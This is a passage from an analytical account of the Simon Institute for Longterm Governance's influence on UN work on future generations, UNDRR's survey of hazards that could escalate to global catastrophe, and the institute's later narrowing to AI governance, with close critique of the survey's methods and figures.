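The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* in April 2023. The United Nations University drafted it, so Stauffer's fellowship connected the institute to the drafters. The briefing and the two "future-proofing" papers do not seem to be public, however. According to its *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* page, the university asks anyone who wants to see submissions to the board to write in. The collaboration took place, but there is no public evidence that the board received the briefing or changed anything because of it.

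The board also had other ways to hear these ideas. Its twelve members included Anne-Marie Slaughter (New America, *UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*, 2023). *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), which she wrote with Toby Ord and two Oxford colleagues, made the case for a declaration three months before the board reported. Slaughter therefore had little need for the Simon Institute to explain existential risk to her, although the other eleven members may have needed it.

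The UN published its first Global Risk Report in 2025, based largely on a survey in which officials, researchers and others rated a list of global risks. The institute's direct contribution was still undecided in July 2022 because the institute was waiting for the official in charge. It could also contribute indirectly through a study with the UN disaster office, but it is unclear whether any of that work reached the report. The alliance of states does not appear to have formed under the institute's leadership. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, later convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations.

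The institute's public record on Our Common Agenda is mostly written advice. In March 2023, Guterres expanded his proposals in a policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (United Nations, 2023). He asked for an envoy, better use of foresight, a declaration and a dedicated intergovernmental forum. The forum took the place of the Trusteeship Council among his main suggestions. He also listed poor management of "extinction-level threats and catastrophic risks" among the dangers to future people. To reassure poorer countries, he wrote that there was "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and considering future ones, but money spent guarding against a rare pandemic is not available for schools.

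Malou Estier answered for the institute in August with *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (Estier, 2023), which she connected with sustainable development as well as existential catastrophe. She supported the Envoy and the Declaration and wanted a more ambitious Futures Lab. A month later, she was one of many contributors to *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues, 2023), a memo on what governments should settle before the summit.

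### From the submission to the Declaration

Estier also endorsed a joint submission on the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement. Future of Climate Cooperation was the contact point, and the nine endorsers came from universities, think tanks, the UN Foundation's fellowship programme and the International Chamber of Commerce. They proposed wording that governments could copy. World leaders adopted the Pact in September 2024, with the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) as an annex.

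| Subject | What the submission proposed | What governments adopted in the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Generations that "do not yet exist but will exist" | Generations "that do not yet exist" |
| Youth | An explicit statement that younger generations are distinct from future ones | A separate paragraph on children and youth, with the distinction left to the definition |
| Time span | Effects on people "many centuries in the future" | None given |
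| Legal status | Intergenerational equity as a "general principle of law" | An observation that many legal systems, and some cultures and religions, promote it |
| UN institutions | A Special Envoy, a Forum for Future Generations and a task force | Governments "take note" of the Envoy proposal, with no forum or task force |
| Reporting | A report on future generations every five years | One report, for a review meeting |
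| National action | An office or post for future generations in each country | A "whole-of-government approach" |

The definitions are very similar, but the submission may not be the reason. It took its wording from the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which legal experts and civil society groups had drawn up over six years, so others could have suggested the same wording just as easily. Guterres had distinguished future generations from youth in 2021, after Ord's advice, and did so again in his policy brief. The submission helped defend this distinction, which others had already persuaded the UN secretariat to accept.

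Governments adopted the definition of future generations but not the legal recognition of their rights. The Maastricht Principles recognise future generations as holders of human rights, as Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* explains. The Declaration doesn't mention the Principles and refers instead to future people's "needs and interests". Its language also softened during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) recalled states' "obligations to future generations", while the preamble that governments adopted refers to a "pledge".

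The Declaration does not mention existential or catastrophic risk either. In it, governments promise to prepare for "future global shocks" and to mitigate the risks of new technologies. In 2022 the institute had aimed to get catastrophic and existential risks into this document, yet the submission it joined did not ask for that. The submission's closest passages concern "unforeseen global shocks" and emerging technologies. Perhaps the endorsers could not agree on anything stronger, or thought governments would refuse it. The Pact warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" near the beginning. The risks and the promises to future people are therefore in different texts, which is roughly the separation the institute's plan had aimed to prevent.

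### Where the proposals stand in 2026

The UN still has no Special Envoy. Weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said that Guterres would make the appointment "in the coming weeks" (Tilbury, *Future Generations in Global Governance*, 2026). In March 2025 Guterres said he would make it later that year (Global Issues, *Pact for the Future*, 2025). That June, the member states' budget committee declined to pay for the post. The UN's tracker for the Declaration now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and current reforms (United Nations, *Paragraph 32(a)*).

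In an open letter, the School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, campaigners called for philanthropists to fund an envoy, which would get around the funding problem. This might work, but an envoy who depends on private donors would be open to the criticism that Cremer and Kemp made of existential risk research. Guterres's tenure ends in December 2026 (CNA, *Guterres enters final UN General Assembly*, 2026), so the decision on an envoy will probably fall to his successor.

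The less visible work has done somewhat better. The Futures Lab exists as a network that builds foresight skills across the UN. Guterres's office is setting up a second network, made up of staff responsible for future generations in each UN body. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* tracker page lists this work as "in progress". The General Assembly will review the Declaration in 2028. By the end of March 2026, UN staff were due to start collecting material for the report meant to inform this review. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)* page lists that step as "not started".

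The Declaration does not provide for the Trusteeship Council's new role or the Emergency Platform. Giving the council a new purpose would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify. In the Pact, governments asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks.

### Does the UN matter?

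Nuño, the sceptical commenter on the year-one update, had doubted that the UN was relevant enough to justify the effort. He pointed to New START and the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny budget. He also described trying to find out how governments had chosen the Sustainable Development Goals, but he couldn't really tell, nor could he tell how much the goals had changed American aid spending. He then built a rough model with a single path from the institute to Our Common Agenda, then to the next set of development goals, and then to foreign aid. He expected the model to be wrong and asked the institute for a better one, but its reply did not include one.

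The institute argued that setting agendas at the UN matters because agreement there can influence national priorities and sometimes leads to treaties. It also argued that the process reveals allies, that the language of Our Common Agenda could shape whatever replaces the Sustainable Development Goals in 2030, and that new UN processes and institutions, once created, could support future generations for decades. These arguments are plausible, but they don't show how likely each step is, which Nuño wanted to know.

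His examples are weaker than they look. New START limited the arsenals of two countries, so they naturally negotiated it between themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds nearly every state, came out of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Biological Weapons Convention's budget shows how little its members will pay, not that UN staff are incompetent. This point does not help the institute much, though, because governments also decide on the Envoy's budget, and they turned it down. According to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026), Guterres ends his tenure with major powers "increasingly" bypassing the organisation.

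The best evidence for agenda-setting is the European Commission's Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, adopted in March 2026, which the Commission presented as the EU's contribution to the Pact for the Future. According to Tilbury, the strategy adds checks to EU lawmaking on how policies affect young people, promises an index of fairness between generations, and addresses housing, jobs and inheritance taxation. These are real changes to how a powerful institution makes decisions, but her account does not mention catastrophic risk, and much of the strategy concerns people who are already alive. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had also promised a commissioner for intergenerational fairness in July 2024, two months before the summit, so the UN agreement may have helped justify the strategy more than it caused it.

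## Catastrophic risk at the UN disaster office, and the move to AI

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), based in Geneva, helps governments carry out the Sendai Framework, a voluntary 2015 agreement to reduce deaths and damage from disasters by 2030. The framework covers both frequent, small disasters and rare, large ones, including those caused by biological and technological hazards. UNDRR could therefore formally already work on engineered pandemics and dangerous AI, so the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance did not have to persuade governments to widen the office's remit.

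Disaster agencies plan mostly for events they have seen before. An engineer designing a flood wall can use decades of river records to estimate the worst flood in a century. Nobody has such records for an engineered pandemic, so plans tend to leave it out, however bad it might be. The Simon Institute wanted to fill this gap and had some useful contacts. UNDRR had expressed interest in catastrophic risk after the Cambridge workshop, and the institute reported in its year-one update that the Swiss government had invited Stauffer to be a youth delegate on disaster risk reduction.

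Governments reviewed the framework at its halfway point, in 2022 and 2023. According to Digital Watch, the institute spoke about advanced AI at the review's high-level meeting and at UNDRR's Global Platform, a large conference on disaster risk. The institute also delivered a study.

### The study on biotechnology and AI

UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) is 61 pages long and was online by mid-March 2023. Its UNDRR web page lists no individual authors, but a later UNDRR publication credits it to "Stauffer, Maxime, and others". The institute therefore seems to have led the writing, although it is unclear how much the others contributed.

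According to the study's summary, the risks of new technologies used to be small compared with their benefits, but this is no longer so, because technology now changes faster than the people who govern its risks can respond. Harm can come from side effects, accidents or deliberate misuse. The study focuses on biotechnology and AI, and UNDRR notes in its summary that both existential risk and technological hazards fall within the Sendai Framework.

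The summary also refers to "growing evidence" that an existential catastrophe is increasingly likely. Such evidence is largely expert judgment. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, with AI contributing about 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics about 1 in 30. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, report criticism that these estimates are subjective and take too little account of the wider literature. The estimates are a reasonable basis for choosing which technologies to study, but they cannot show whether the risk is rising.

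### Which hazards could escalate

The institute's larger project with UNDRR was more systematic. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which known hazards could lead to a global or existential catastrophe. The seven authors included both of the institute's founders, two Cambridge researchers, and staff of UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies. They held their first expert consultation on 9 September 2022 and published the results on 14 September 2023.

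They used three standard terms from disaster research. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure means that people, buildings or other assets are in its path. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make those people and assets easier to harm.

In a huge volcanic eruption, for example, the hazard is the gases that block sunlight. People who depend on the affected harvests are exposed, and they are more vulnerable if their countries store little food. The same eruption could therefore cause either a few hard years or a famine. The authors started with hazards partly because most research on catastrophic risk does. This made the two fields easier to connect, but it left vulnerabilities, which disaster agencies can often do more about, for later work.

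UNDRR and the Science Council had already catalogued 302 hazards, from flash floods to cyberattacks, because UNDRR saw the lack of standard definitions as a barrier to sharing information about risk. Stauffer and colleagues reviewed the literature on catastrophic risk and surveyed specialists in expert groups linked to UNDRR, asking which of these hazards could escalate and how. They used 254 responses and discussed the results at a second consultation on 17 March 2023.

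They scored each hazard by the share of respondents with an opinion on it who said it could escalate. For international armed conflict, 26 said yes and nobody said no, a score of 100 per cent. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, a score of 49 per cent. They excluded hazards with fewer than five responses and listed the ten with the highest scores, without ranking them.

| Type | Hazard | Harm that Stauffer and colleagues describe |
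|---|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols | A colder, drier climate and lost food for 1 to 2.9 billion people |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics | Mass illness and death, strained hospitals and social unrest |
| Biological | Antimicrobial resistance | Infections that drugs cannot treat, with 4.95 million associated deaths in 2019 |
| Biological | Harmful algal blooms | Dead fish, poisoned seafood and losses to fish farming |
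| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Famine that could kill up to 5 billion people |
| Technological | Radiation agents | Cancer, and contamination of thousands of square kilometres |
| Technological | Infrastructure disruption | Failure of communications, power grids and pipelines |
| Technological | Hazards related to the Internet of things | Cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and energy supplies through connected devices |
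| Social | International armed conflict | Destruction, displacement and possibly nuclear war |
| Social | Environmental degradation from conflict | Pollution, deforestation and further instability |

Climate change and AI were not in the catalogue, so respondents could not score them. The authors thought they had been omitted because they were emerging or because each covered many hazards. After some respondents pointed out the omission, the authors added both as forces that can create or worsen other hazards. Climate change can damage harvests and make pandemics more likely. AI could help someone design a pathogen, could speed up a military crisis, or could pursue goals its developers did not intend.

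### How much the survey can show

Flash floods did not make the list, but the responses about them suggest how people may have understood the survey. Nearly half of those who gave an opinion said that flash floods had escalation potential, though it is hard to imagine one leading to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Some respondents may have had a very long chain of consequences in mind, but many probably took "escalation" to mean a disaster getting much worse, as people in disaster management normally would. If so, some hazards may be on the list for the same reason. The authors write that algal blooms could become "a major environmental crisis", which is much less severe than a global catastrophe.

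The small counts are another problem, because a hazard with five yes answers and no dissent scores 100 per cent, the same as armed conflict with 26. If specialists were evenly split on all 302 hazards and five of them answered on each, the chance of five yes answers would be 1 in 32, so about nine hazards would get a perfect score by luck. The real survey was certainly better than this, and luck does not plausibly explain 26 to 0. But the paper gives counts only for armed conflict and flash floods, so readers cannot tell how reliable the other nine results are.

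The survey recruited through UNDRR's networks. People who study a hazard may overrate it, and specialists in disaster reduction may know more about floods than about nuclear strategy, but the survey reached well beyond the usual circle of existential risk researchers. In Sundaram and Mani's search of the academic literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, authors in the United States and Britain accounted for about 65 per cent of the work and authors in Africa for about 1 per cent.

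An event can be unlikely even if everyone agrees that it could happen. Stauffer and colleagues put the probability of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at 1 in 6 per century. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia was that large, and it caused crop failures as far away as Europe and North America but killed far less than a tenth of humanity. The scores also do not measure how many people a hazard would kill. A government could use the list to decide what to investigate but would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on each hazard.

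The authors disclosed that the institute paid for the literature review and the survey. There is no sign that this distorted the scores, and a funder worried about human extinction would have been unlikely to choose algal blooms. The treatment of AI deserves more caution. The authors did not report how many respondents had mentioned it, but they gave it more space than any of the ten scored hazards and called it an existential risk "in and of itself", citing the institute's own study on biotechnology and AI. Their concern about AI did not come from the survey scores, though they also supported it with plenty of independent research on particular dangers of AI.

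### COVID-19 and the 10 per cent threshold

Stauffer and colleagues used a common threshold for a global catastrophe, the loss of 10 per cent of humanity, which they acknowledged was arbitrary. They also counted events that would change humanity's future course. They estimated that COVID-19 had killed between 6 and 20 million people and wrote that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger.

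With a world population of about 8 billion, the threshold is 800 million deaths. That is about 133 times the lower COVID estimate but only 40 times the higher one, so "at least 100 times" is wrong for much of the range. It would be right for the whole range under the stricter threshold of 25 per cent, or 2 billion deaths, which Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2022.

The mistake does not affect the main point, that the threshold is far beyond anything today's disaster agencies have dealt with. According to Sundaram and Mani, the 1918 influenza killed at most about 5.4 per cent of the world's population. Planning for a repeat of that pandemic, the worst of the past hundred years or so, therefore means preparing for at most about half the death toll that would meet the threshold. They name the Black Death as an event that did pass it, with estimates that it killed more than half of the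 population.

### From common features to recommendations

No list will include every future danger, so Stauffer and colleagues also identified ten features that dangerous hazards have in common. Such hazards tend to grow exponentially, affect several continents, spread harm from one sector to another and change societies irreversibly. They overwhelm emergency services, erode the trust countries need in order to cooperate, and are uncertain and complex. Governments have to share responsibility for them. Many of them come from technology, and many have never happened before or result from current development.

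The study's most promising idea is that a government that prepares for these features may be better prepared for a hazard that nobody has thought of. A plan for keeping hospitals running when local services fail, for example, is useful in both a pandemic and a long power cut. However, the authors mostly illustrated each feature with one or two hazards and did not check every hazard against every feature. A volcanic eruption, for instance, does not come from technology or grow exponentially. Global reach is a shared feature largely because the authors looked for hazards that could cause a global catastrophe.

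The authors matched each feature with a weakness in how governments manage risk, and gave a past example that fell short of a global catastrophe. In the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, the World Health Organization and the affected countries responded slowly to a fast-growing disease, and more than 11,000 people died. In 2011, two research groups made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals, which set off a debate about how to oversee such work. The bird flu case is an example of what the institute's main working paper called poor temporal fit, because the research moved faster than the rules.

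The recommendations are mostly general. The authors wanted researchers to study how large disasters spread and to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop them growing, but gave no examples of such actions. They wanted governments to add measures against escalation to their existing contingency plans and test those plans regularly. They also recommended helping countries with little capacity to manage risk to build it, and closer work between public authorities and companies.

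Stauffer and colleagues wrote that the central parts of government should probably deal with global catastrophic risks, because disaster authorities already have enough to do. This is sensible, since only a head of government can order the health, defence and technology ministries to work together. It also means that UNDRR's natural partners, the disaster agencies, could not carry out the most important advice in a UNDRR publication on their own.

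They also claimed that planning for realistic worst cases makes societies more resilient to all disasters. This is true of some measures, such as better disease surveillance, but much less true of others. A food reserve for a nuclear winter, for example, would do little to protect a town below a failing dam.

### What happened after publication

UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* included an online session on what the study meant for national and international governance. UNDRR's director, Paola Albrito, chaired it, and the speakers included a disaster specialist from NASA and the health attaché of the US mission in Geneva, the kind of people the institute had hoped to reach. But three of the seven people on the programme had written the study, and another, the former head of Jamaica's disaster office, had given feedback on it. The session shows that UNDRR was willing to promote the study, but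 not that any government adopted it.

The catalogue of hazards, which UNDRR and the Science Council were already updating, offered a more concrete opportunity. The authors suggested that their findings on climate change and AI could inform the new version. If AI had an entry, agencies that use the catalogue as a checklist would have to consider it. It is unclear whether the study influenced the update.

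Sundaram and Mani's review came out in May 2025, but UNDRR and the Science Council had commissioned it to inform the hazard study. Its contents closely match the literature review that the institute paid for, so it is probably the same work, updated before release. Sundaram and Mani found that governments mostly manage catastrophic risks one hazard at a time. Even for biological and nuclear weapons, where the rules are relatively advanced, they thought it unclear whether anyone had planned for the most extreme scenarios.

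Others besides the institute also brought existential risk to UNDRR's attention. One effective altruist gave most of the credit to James Throup of ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global catastrophes, and to Virginia Murray, a British public health expert. Murray's influence is plausible, since she was the hazard catalogue's lead author and Sundaram and Mani thanked her for her help. Throup's is harder to assess. Neither their acknowledgements nor those in the hazard study mention him, but advice of this kind often leaves no public trace. The institute's contribution is much better documented, but it consists of writing and paying for research, which is different from prompting UNDRR's interest in the first place.

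### The narrowing to AI

In its year-one update, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance wrote that it would focus on existential risk until at least 2025, and would for now work on risk governance in general instead of specific threats such as AI. It argued that the general approach suited international discussions better and avoided making the institute look partisan. Within about a year, it had narrowed its focus to AI governance. Digital Watch dates the change to 2023 and gives the institute's reason, that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies of our time".

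This explains why AI is important, but not why the institute dropped the other risks. Its own study had covered biotechnology alongside AI, and meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention were held nearby. The institute's *GDC submission* gives a more practical explanation. The institute had held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with diplomats, UN staff, companies and academics. These had identified AI governance as an important subject for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology that governments were about to negotiate. The institute wanted to influence the UN, and the compact gave it a negotiation on AI to contribute to. ChatGPT had also appeared in November 2022, and diplomats suddenly had many more questions about AI than about risks such as supervolcanoes.

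Funding may also have contributed to the move to AI. The Future Fund, the institute's largest known backer, collapsed in the same month. Open Philanthropy later granted the institute $1.46 million over two years under its programme on risks from advanced AI. This was about $730,000 a year, several times what the institute had raised in its first year. However, the grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy still described the institute as working on global catastrophic risks and on behalf of "present and future generations". It is unclear from the available evidence whether the prospect of AI funding encouraged the move or the move attracted the funding.

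The institute narrowed its focus around mid-March 2023, when Stauffer and Seifert had promised the board's verdict on it. By then the institute had a peer-reviewed paper and a study on UNDRR's website, and the second consultation on hazards took place that same week. The board's other measures depended on surveys and case studies of what policymakers had learned and used. The institute does not seem to have published any of these, or a verdict. It stayed open, so the board evidently did not use its power to close it. The board may have reviewed the results in private, or the institute may have changed direction without a formal review.
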